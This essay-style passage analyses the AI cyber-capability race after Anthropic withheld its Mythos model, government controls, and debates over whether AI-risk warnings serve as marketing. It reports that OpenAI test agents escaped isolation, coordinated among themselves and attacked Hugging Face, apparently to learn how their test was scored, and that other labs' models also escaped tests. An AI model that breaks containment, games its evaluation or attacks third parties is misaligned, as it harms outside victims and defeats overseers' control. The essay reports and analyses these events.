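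On the day of Anthropic's announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small group of companies (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse a program without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI also opened its access programme to thousands of individual defenders and objected to anyone trying to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." Anthropic had just chosen some 50 organisations to receive Mythos. Competition may have affected the date and wording of OpenAI's announcement, but the programme predated the news about Mythos.

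The more capable GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Mythos Preview. A general model of that size takes months to train and test, so OpenAI must have started work on it well before April. In May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes as more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more skilled.

### How long Anthropic's lead lasted

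Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would need six to 18 months to release models as powerful as Mythos Preview. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* put OpenAI about six months behind, citing reports at the time.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much smaller gap. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 took over the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. A newer version of Mythos did better. Mythos Preview also succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks in a separate collection. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them but needed a larger computing allowance for the sixth. By late June, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos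 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Release dates make the race look closer than it was, because Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally before it announced the model. Epoch AI's comparison with the long-run trend put the two models about four months apart. That is still too short for OpenAI to have started and finished a matching general model after reading Anthropic's warning. Progress had also sped up before Anthropic published anything about Mythos. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months in November.

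### Google and the Chinese developers

| Developer | Model and date in 2026 | Planned access | Earlier related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | Access programme, February |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, 7 May | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Access programme, February |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, 21 July | Governments and trusted partners | CodeMender, October 2025 |
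| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August | Online customers at once; public download after about two weeks of safety tests | GLM-5.2, June |

Google introduced CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs software flaws, six months before the Mythos announcement, and offered it to more outsiders in May. AIChief's *Google Takes On Anthropic’s Mythos* links the wider burst of activity in AI security to Mythos. Google later introduced a specialised model, which *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) promoted as a small, cheap alternative to large security models. CodeMender runs the model several times over the same software. In one comparison with equal numbers of runs, it found 55 confirmed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 36.

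By September Google had more than 650 partners in a restricted programme for its next security model. Flynn (2026) explained in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that partners must give access only to their internal security teams and use protections such as multi-factor authentication. Google's first specialised model came fifteen weeks after the Mythos announcement, which was probably long enough to adapt an existing model. Google may therefore have built the specialised model in response to Mythos, but it hasn't published when it started.

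By late April, the Chinese security company 360 had already spent months promoting an AI agent that it credited with finding nearly 1,000 unknown flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026). it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning* quotes its founder, Zhou Hongyi, as arguing in 2018 that whoever mastered automated flaw-finding would have the advantage in cyber conflict. In June, 360 presented a system called Tulongfeng, which Zhou considered equal to Mythos. Quartz (2026) reported that the company credited Tulongfeng with finding 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability, but said that 360 compensated with its own security data and software.

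Z.ai, a Chinese developer of general models, provides stronger evidence of a change after April. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* pointed out that the public results did not show that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at writing exploits or carrying out whole attacks.

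Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which it had trained further on tasks that rewarded finding security flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, its score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 78%. China had caught up on one measure of flaw-finding within about four months, but not on writing exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most.

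Z.ai put extra effort into training its models to find software flaws after Mythos had made that skill famous, which is consistent with Mythos having sped up the race. But the company was also improving its models' general programming, and no published record shows that it chose this training because of Anthropic. The models' ability to write exploits improved more than Z.ai had intended.

Models on general sale may have helped Chinese developers more than Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview did. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which its rivals were selling (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). This technique is called distillation. Anthropic told competitors what Mythos Preview could do, but withholding the model kept them from training on its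 answers.

### Washington's defences and controls

The American government first responded by seeking to use Mythos itself. In April it was moving to give federal agencies some version of the model, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The defence secretary had begun removing Anthropic's products from military work in March, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, kept working with the company.

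On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) doesn't name Mythos. But Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) presents the order as an attempt to strengthen defences after models like Mythos exposed serious flaws. The House Republican Policy Committee's briefing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also links to an article about Mythos when it explains the danger.

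Much of the order is about defence. It sets up a clearinghouse in which officials, AI companies and operators of essential services can find flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and to look for funding for them. These steps fit the finding closely, because Mythos had shown that defenders would soon have many more flaws to fix.

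The order's oversight provisions are weaker. Agencies must develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and the head of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

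Fear of losing the race helped to weaken the executive order's oversight rules. Trump had cancelled a stricter version in May, saying that it could hurt American competitiveness. A source told Axios that David Sacks, an informal adviser and former White House AI chief, got the period of government access shortened and the scheme made voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. The final order brought more oversight than there was before Mythos but less than some officials had wanted. Trump's ambition to dominate AI long predated Mythos, and his administration had published a plan for it in July 2025.

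Ten days after the order, the government used compulsory powers anyway. Its export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at officials' request. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can no longer treat the voluntary scheme as voluntary. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but these events support its argument. The administration declined to publish the final scheme, so outsiders can't check whether it treats companies equally.

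In May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Mythos may have made the agreements more urgent, but the government already had a testing programme. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and the announcement, which doesn't mention Mythos, builds on earlier partnerships that the government had renegotiated.

### Britain and the European Union

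British officials focused on defence. Besides the April letter to business leaders, the National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI to find flaws. In June, it and its American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes the warning and interprets it as an admission that governments could no longer keep these abilities away from criminals.

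AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings. It also treats the gap between closed models and downloadable ones as time for defenders to prepare, though that time is useful only if organisations use it to repair their systems.

The European Union adopted its main rules for advanced models in 2024, so they were not a response to Mythos. They require developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the same law set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing those duties. Mythos may still influence how the Commission uses its powers.

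### Chinese calls to catch up

Few Chinese commentators loudly doubted Anthropic's claims, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions. A writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model. An anonymous security researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their systems first, since AI would let people with little skill carry out attacks.

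Others saw a commercial strategy. A writer for Founder Park, a site for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that feared hackers. The same writer worried that if the best models were no longer on public sale, weaker laboratories could not copy them or even learn how they worked. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry that warnings make rivals speed up, because the writer feared that secrecy after the warning would leave them behind.

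China-based analysts at IDC, a market research firm, objected to the exclusion of Chinese companies from Project Glasswing. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use many of the same operating systems and open-source programs as the project's partners, but would have to find the flaws in that software themselves. The complaint is partly overstated, because Chinese users can install fixes once developers release them. Anthropic could have eased the concern further by making sure Chinese operators heard about those fixes promptly, without giving them the model.

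Zhou Hongyi made the clearest call to catch up. He compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that China must develop an equivalent (OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*). Zhou was promoting his own flaw-finding system, so he had much the same commercial reason as Anthropic to stress the danger.

In August, Bloomberg's sources said Chinese officials were worried that the United States could use models like Mythos as weapons and were asking why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. The Next Web reported that the officials were drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first. These reports are evidence that relations had become more hostile, but not that the Chinese government had started a new programme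 to build a model like Mythos.

The officials wanted access to the technology and a way to retaliate, and nobody in ChinaTalk's collection suggested that both countries restrict such models. Z.ai showed a form of restraint by delaying GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but the company acted alone and planned to let anyone download the model afterwards.

### When the warning itself recommends a race

Anthropic itself had presented Mythos in competitive terms, arguing that it gave America and its allies another reason to keep a decisive lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the case for such a lead at much greater length in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's work by 2027. He expected that superhuman systems would probably follow and would give the country that controlled them a decisive military advantage. He urged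 American labs to protect their secrets from China and predicted that the US government would take charge of a national project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner also gave a safety reason for racing. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could spend part of it making its AI safe, but that a two-month lead would be too short for this. Once America was clearly ahead, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. This agrees with the race models in which a larger gap lets the leader take more care, but it depends on China not speeding up in response, and a public essay urging America to win gives China a reason to speed up.

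The same month, Aschenbrenner announced that he was starting an investment firm focused on advanced AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund gave him a financial interest in people believing his forecast, but it is also consistent with him sincerely believing it, since he was betting on what he had predicted. The fund probably had little direct effect on how fast AI advanced, because it mostly traded existing shares, which gives companies no new money.

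His policy advice may have mattered more. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence. The timing is consistent with the essay having influenced the commission, though the idea could have come from many other sources.

A test result leaves officials more choices than an argument for a race does. American agencies used the news about Mythos to justify repairing software and testing models, Sacks argued for fewer restrictions, and Zhou argued for a Chinese equivalent. Aschenbrenner urged mainly one course of action, so the readers he persuaded were more likely to support a race. A company can reduce this effect by publishing what its model did and what defenders should fix, without arguing for national dominance. AISI did this when it reported on Mythos Preview and advised organisations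 to improve their basic security. Leaving out the argument for dominance would not have stopped Zhou, who could make his case from the result alone, but he would have had one fewer American statement to answer.

### Whether real harm would have slowed the race more

Some critics of Anthropic's caution argue that a careless release would have reduced risk in the long run. If criminals had used Mythos to break into a bank and a government department, the public might have demanded laws that slowed AI development. In their view, Anthropic prevented both the attack and the public reaction, which let the race continue. People who make this argument tend to have little confidence in it.

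Withholding Mythos barely slowed Anthropic's competitors, but the warning about it, which involved no known victims, led to more federal oversight than an earlier attack using Anthropic's models. Earlier incidents had not produced much restraint, although officials plausibly respond more strongly to victims than to test results. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its models to automate a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The next month Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from differing state laws.

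A larger attack might have had a different effect. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by late summer members of Congress had introduced bills to control advanced AI. Z.ai and Google still released stronger models in August and September. A disaster at a bank could provoke a strong reaction, but given these releases, it is hard to be confident that any slowdown would last.

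Governments might also have responded by racing. Cyberattacks are often hard to trace, and officials who blamed a foreign state could have spent more on offensive AI. The controls of June 2026 suggest another likely outcome, since they kept one company's models off the market for less than three weeks while its competitors carried on.

Suppose an attack would do 10 units of harm, and lasting limits on AI would prevent 100 units later. The attack would have to raise the chance of those limits by 10 percentage points for its expected benefit to equal its harm. If it also had a 10% chance of provoking a military race that did 50 units of harm, the required increase would be 15 points. The true figures are unknown, but the harm comes first and is far more certain than the benefit.

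Releasing Mythos without safeguards would also have taken away defenders' head start. Mozilla could not have repaired Firefox before attackers had the same model, and smaller projects would have been further behind. Anthropic knew what Mythos could do, so it would have been knowingly exposing people to attack in the hope that their losses would change the law.

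## The warnings of July to November 2026 and the charge that fear sells

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was about what the model could do if someone told it to hack. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked other companies without anyone telling them to. Over the next few months, leaders and employees of the top laboratories warned that AI was advancing too fast to be safe, while Anthropic prepared the largest stock-market listing on record. Many critics concluded that the talk of extinction was helping to sell the technology.

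### From the break-in to the stock market

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also escaped from tests, as Leigh Phillips recounts in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026).

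Also in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. They wrote that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. By early September, Anthropic had temporarily changed its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed limits outsiders could verify.

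On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt." His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

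A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, although the break-in had done little damage, he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

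Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had planned to sell them at $70 to $78 each but sold them at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026). The sale raised $81 billion. The shares closed that first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Eleven days later Amodei published a second essay, in which he proposed new laws and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

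A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks to its business. In September, the TechCrunch editor Sean O'Kane joked that Anthropic's lawyers were working out how to tell investors that its technology might destroy humanity, which would badly affect the business. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the discussion in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Anthropic told investors in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

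Such disclosures are a poor guide to what a company fears. Lawyers tend to list even remote dangers, because investors can't easily sue over a risk the company warned them about. But a specific statement about the company's own technology deserves more weight than the same claim in an essay, because investors can sue if it is false.

### Criti-hype without a plot

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term criti-hype in 2021, defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." Even when nobody is lying, a critic who accepts a company's boast about its product and warns of terrible consequences passes the boast on to people who would have doubted it from a salesman.

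Richard Seymour applied the idea to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He didn't doubt that both men believed what they said. In his view, though, a warning of extinction is also a request for money, because the companies use the danger to justify building the technology. They argue that if careful people hold back, worse people will build it instead.

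Seymour also argued that the case for the danger itself rests on a confusion. Researchers talk about a model's goals because this helps them predict its behaviour, but he thinks a language model no more has goals than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers go wrong when they treat these supposed goals as real causes that could lead the model to deceive people or seize resources. The July break-in makes this argument less reassuring, because OpenAI's agents attacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack, whether or not they had goals in any deep sense. Seymour's argument is more useful against confident claims about what goals a future system would have.

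In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, did not deny the danger but wrote that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not." He recalled that Elon Musk and others had called for a pause on powerful AI in March 2023, and that companies had since attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. This is weak evidence that the warnings attracted the money, because AI products also improved enormously in those years. But it does show that three years of warnings about extinction had not frightened investors away.

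These criticisms contain three claims: that talk of danger makes the product look powerful, that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does, and that it encourages regulations that favour the companies already in the lead. Each could be true even if everyone giving the warnings is sincere, and each needs different evidence.

### Danger as proof of power

Serazio summed up the first claim as "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Kirsten Korosec of TechCrunch thought that the more dangerous a company's models seemed, the more highly investors might value it, because they would see the danger as a sign of technical leadership. She didn't think the warnings were necessarily planned as marketing.

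The inference works better for some warnings than for others. When Anthropic reported that Mythos could write exploits, a bank could reasonably conclude that the model was good at security work. The break-in showed that OpenAI's agents were skilled, but also that OpenAI couldn't control them. A business that wants an agent to answer its emails needs one that does only what it is told. O'Kane thought the recent incidents looked less like promotion than like a sign that companies had not fully mastered their own models.

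Serazio's research on advertising also suggests that fear is a poor way to reach ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies paid to show AI organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. If fear does sell, it probably works mainly on investors and security departments.

Amodei's essays support the first claim better than the incidents do, because they combine warnings with promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier* opens by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei feels obliged to begin with AI's great potential and asserts that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. A reader who accepts Amodei's forecast that AI's abilities will grow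 rapidly has reason for both hope and fear, and an investor can act on the hope. Amodei could have asked for a slowdown and described the break-in without the medical forecast, although he needed some account of the benefits to explain why he didn't want to stop altogether.

### Attention to present harms

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that people were "talking about existential risk" again while neglecting existing dangers, such as military AI that helps to kill people. The AP article, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), lists data centres, surveillance and uncontrolled hacking incidents among the subjects the companies would rather avoid. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) likewise claims that talk of an AI apocalypse misdirects opposition and regulation.

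The complaint doesn't fit Amodei's essay very well, because one of his two reasons for slowing down was a hacking incident that had already happened. But the essay contains little about military AI or the electricity that data centres use, so it could still draw news coverage away from those subjects.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in 2025. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence that worrying about catastrophe doesn't simply make people worry less about present harms. But the experiments didn't measure newspaper space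 or legislative time, where giving more to one subject leaves less for others.

Branko Marcetic described a different harm from exaggeration in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He argued that overstating AI's abilities had encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it was ready, and had made those who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. The content of the warning matters here too. A warning that AI may soon outwit everyone could plausibly make a hospital manager quicker to adopt it and accept its mistakes, while a warning about agents that ignore instructions should make the manager more cautious.

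### Rules that favour the leaders

The third claim is that frightened governments will write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should regulate itself.

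Testing requirements could well have this effect. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue at May's annual rate of $47 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million. A government can reduce the problem by applying the rules only to frontier models, since hardly any small companies can afford to train one.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would work differently. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones. This would hold back the company with the best model most, because companies further behind have less to gain from using their newest models immediately.

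An agreement that slowed every company equally would be more comfortable for the leader, because it would preserve its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this to reassure companies, which are unlikely to slow down if it means falling behind. But a competitor in third place could fairly object that the agreement would keep it there. Agreements between competitors also raise legal difficulties, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms would need government support.

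If the companies were using fear to obtain convenient rules, they were taking a considerable risk, because they couldn't be sure of getting the kind of regulation they wanted. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI research, according to Phillips. President Trump called the danger a hoax and saw no need for new regulations. Ortutay reported before the listing that investors worried about a crackdown by the next Congress.

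### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered all three claims in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb."

He supported the first point with a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control over humanity's future, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun,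 runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried, which is hard to explain if AI executives issue warnings simply to raise their valuations.

This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence that the fear is correct. Academics who take no money from AI companies can still be influenced by ideas that circulate throughout the field. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blamed journalists for assuming that people who build a technology must know best about its dangers. He thought the industry had used a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines to set the terms of the debate. The survey can't resolve that objection, because its respondents are the same kind of expert. The 10% figures are also personal judgments, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

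Alexander's historical evidence is more specific. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a discussion of the danger from superintelligence, and a 62-page record of it survives. In a 2017 interview, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried that competition would push companies to neglect safety and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and win.

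Those records make it very unlikely that Amodei made up his fears to sell Anthropic's shares, but the fears may still have had a commercial effect. Seymour notes that worry about AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Amodei founded Anthropic because he believed a careful company could make the whole industry safer. Sincere concern therefore helped create two of the companies that now lead the race. Google and others would have built powerful AI anyway, but probably with fewer strong competitors.

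| Alexander's reply | Danger implies power | Fear distracts from present harms | Fear leads to rules that favour leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts worry too | Companies did not invent the danger, but it may still impress investors | Leaves this open, since independent experts can also crowd out other subjects | Independent experts have little to gain from such rules |
| Leaders warned before they had companies | Good evidence of belief, but not about the effect on sales | Makes it unlikely that they invented the fear as a distraction | Amodei wanted companies to cooperate before he had a lead to protect |
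| The plot would be a poor one | Fear may also drive buyers away | Alarm can bring more scrutiny of AI in general | Companies can't choose which rules frightened politicians write |

Alexander set out to refute the idea of a conspiracy, and he does. His replies are much weaker against Seymour and Serazio, who had both allowed that the warnings could be sincere. Someone who accepts every fact Alexander cites can still believe that Anthropic raised more money from investors because its chief executive sounded frightened.

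### What caution cost the companies

Comparing what the companies lost with what they gained is a better test of whether fear benefits them. The break-in hurt OpenAI. The company paused training, and on 16 November California sued it, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

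These consequences show that publicity about dangerous AI can hurt a company, but they are little evidence of whether the company is sincere. OpenAI didn't choose the attack as advertising and could hardly have hidden it from the companies it harmed. California wasn't objecting to a warning, either. The European inquiry could still discourage disclosure, because a company that finds a similar escape before anyone else notices now knows that reporting it may lead regulators to investigate.

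Coxon's resignation is clearer evidence of sincerity, because he probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars only weeks before the listing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million. But the sincerity of these two employees doesn't explain why Anthropic responded to Coxon's post as it did. The Associated Press reported that the companies saw the post as a chance to promote their own safety work just when they needed money from investors.

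Anthropic's own sacrifices came mostly after the listing. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and it would not use a new frontier model to improve future ones for 14 days after training it.

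The cost of the training delay is hard to estimate. Before the listing, Anthropic had committed to spending $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, or about $8 billion every six weeks. If the delay left a tenth of that capacity idle, it would waste about $800 million. But Anthropic could use the spare chips for smaller experiments or to serve customers, so the loss may be much lower. Stopping general releases could cost more, because a competitor might win customers with a better model in the meantime.

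The safety benefit of the delay looks small as well. Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but his group, the AI Futures Project, used a model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is probably so much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals haven't stopped.

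The 14-day wait might achieve more, since it applies again to each new model that advances the frontier. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would carry on with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, Anthropic's 14-day wait would provide about a tenth of a year, and the 60-day wait, the shortest legal wait he proposed, about a third.

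The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejected a pause because he thought it unworkable and feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. His warning, like Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, therefore still included an argument for staying ahead.

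The pledges are modest evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings. A company that wanted only publicity could have published the essay without delaying anything, and Amodei announced the delay too late to help sell the new shares. But a company that believed the next year might be catastrophic would presumably give up more than a few weeks, unless it expected its rivals to take the lead and behave worse. Amodei holds something close to that view, so he could be sincere despite the small sacrifice, which shows how much competition limits what his company will do alone.

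Amodei also does not think that caution has to be bad for business. In his second essay he described a "race to the top", in which a company known for responsible behaviour attracts good staff and its rivals copy the behaviour to compete. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that something similar sometimes happens with customers. If he is right, some of Anthropic's sacrifices will end up helping its business. This makes sacrifice a weaker test of sincerity, but competitors are also more likely to adopt a precaution if it is profitable. Amodei acknowledged that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

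### How investors and voters reacted

Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price after two months of public argument about whether its technology would kill everyone, so the argument did not scare investors away. Fear may have helped sell the shares, or investors may have ignored the warnings and looked at revenue. Ortutay took the high price as a sign of enthusiasm for AI shares in general.

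The growth of Anthropic's valuation doesn't suggest that talk of extinction had a special effect. The valuation rose two and a half times between February and late May, before the break-in and Coxon's resignation. It then rose by slightly more than half in the nearly six months before the listing. Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so this doesn't show that the later warnings put investors off. But anyone who thinks fear drove the price has to explain why it rose faster before the most frightening statements.

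Anthropic's shares also rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The listing implies about 18 billion shares, so the rise added roughly $130 billion to Anthropic's value. That is many times any plausible cost of the six-week delay, which seems to strongly support the sceptics.

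One morning's trading is weak evidence. The price had fallen below $83 the week before, and on the first day it had dropped 13% between the opening and the close, so a move of 8% was not unusual for this share. Investors may have liked the prospect of laws that protected the leading company, or of a smaller risk of accidents and lawsuits, or they may have been responding to something else. A stronger test would compare how this share and other AI shares moved on the days of several announcements. Better still, researchers could describe the same product to two groups of professional buyers, include a danger warning for only one group, and ask what each would pay.

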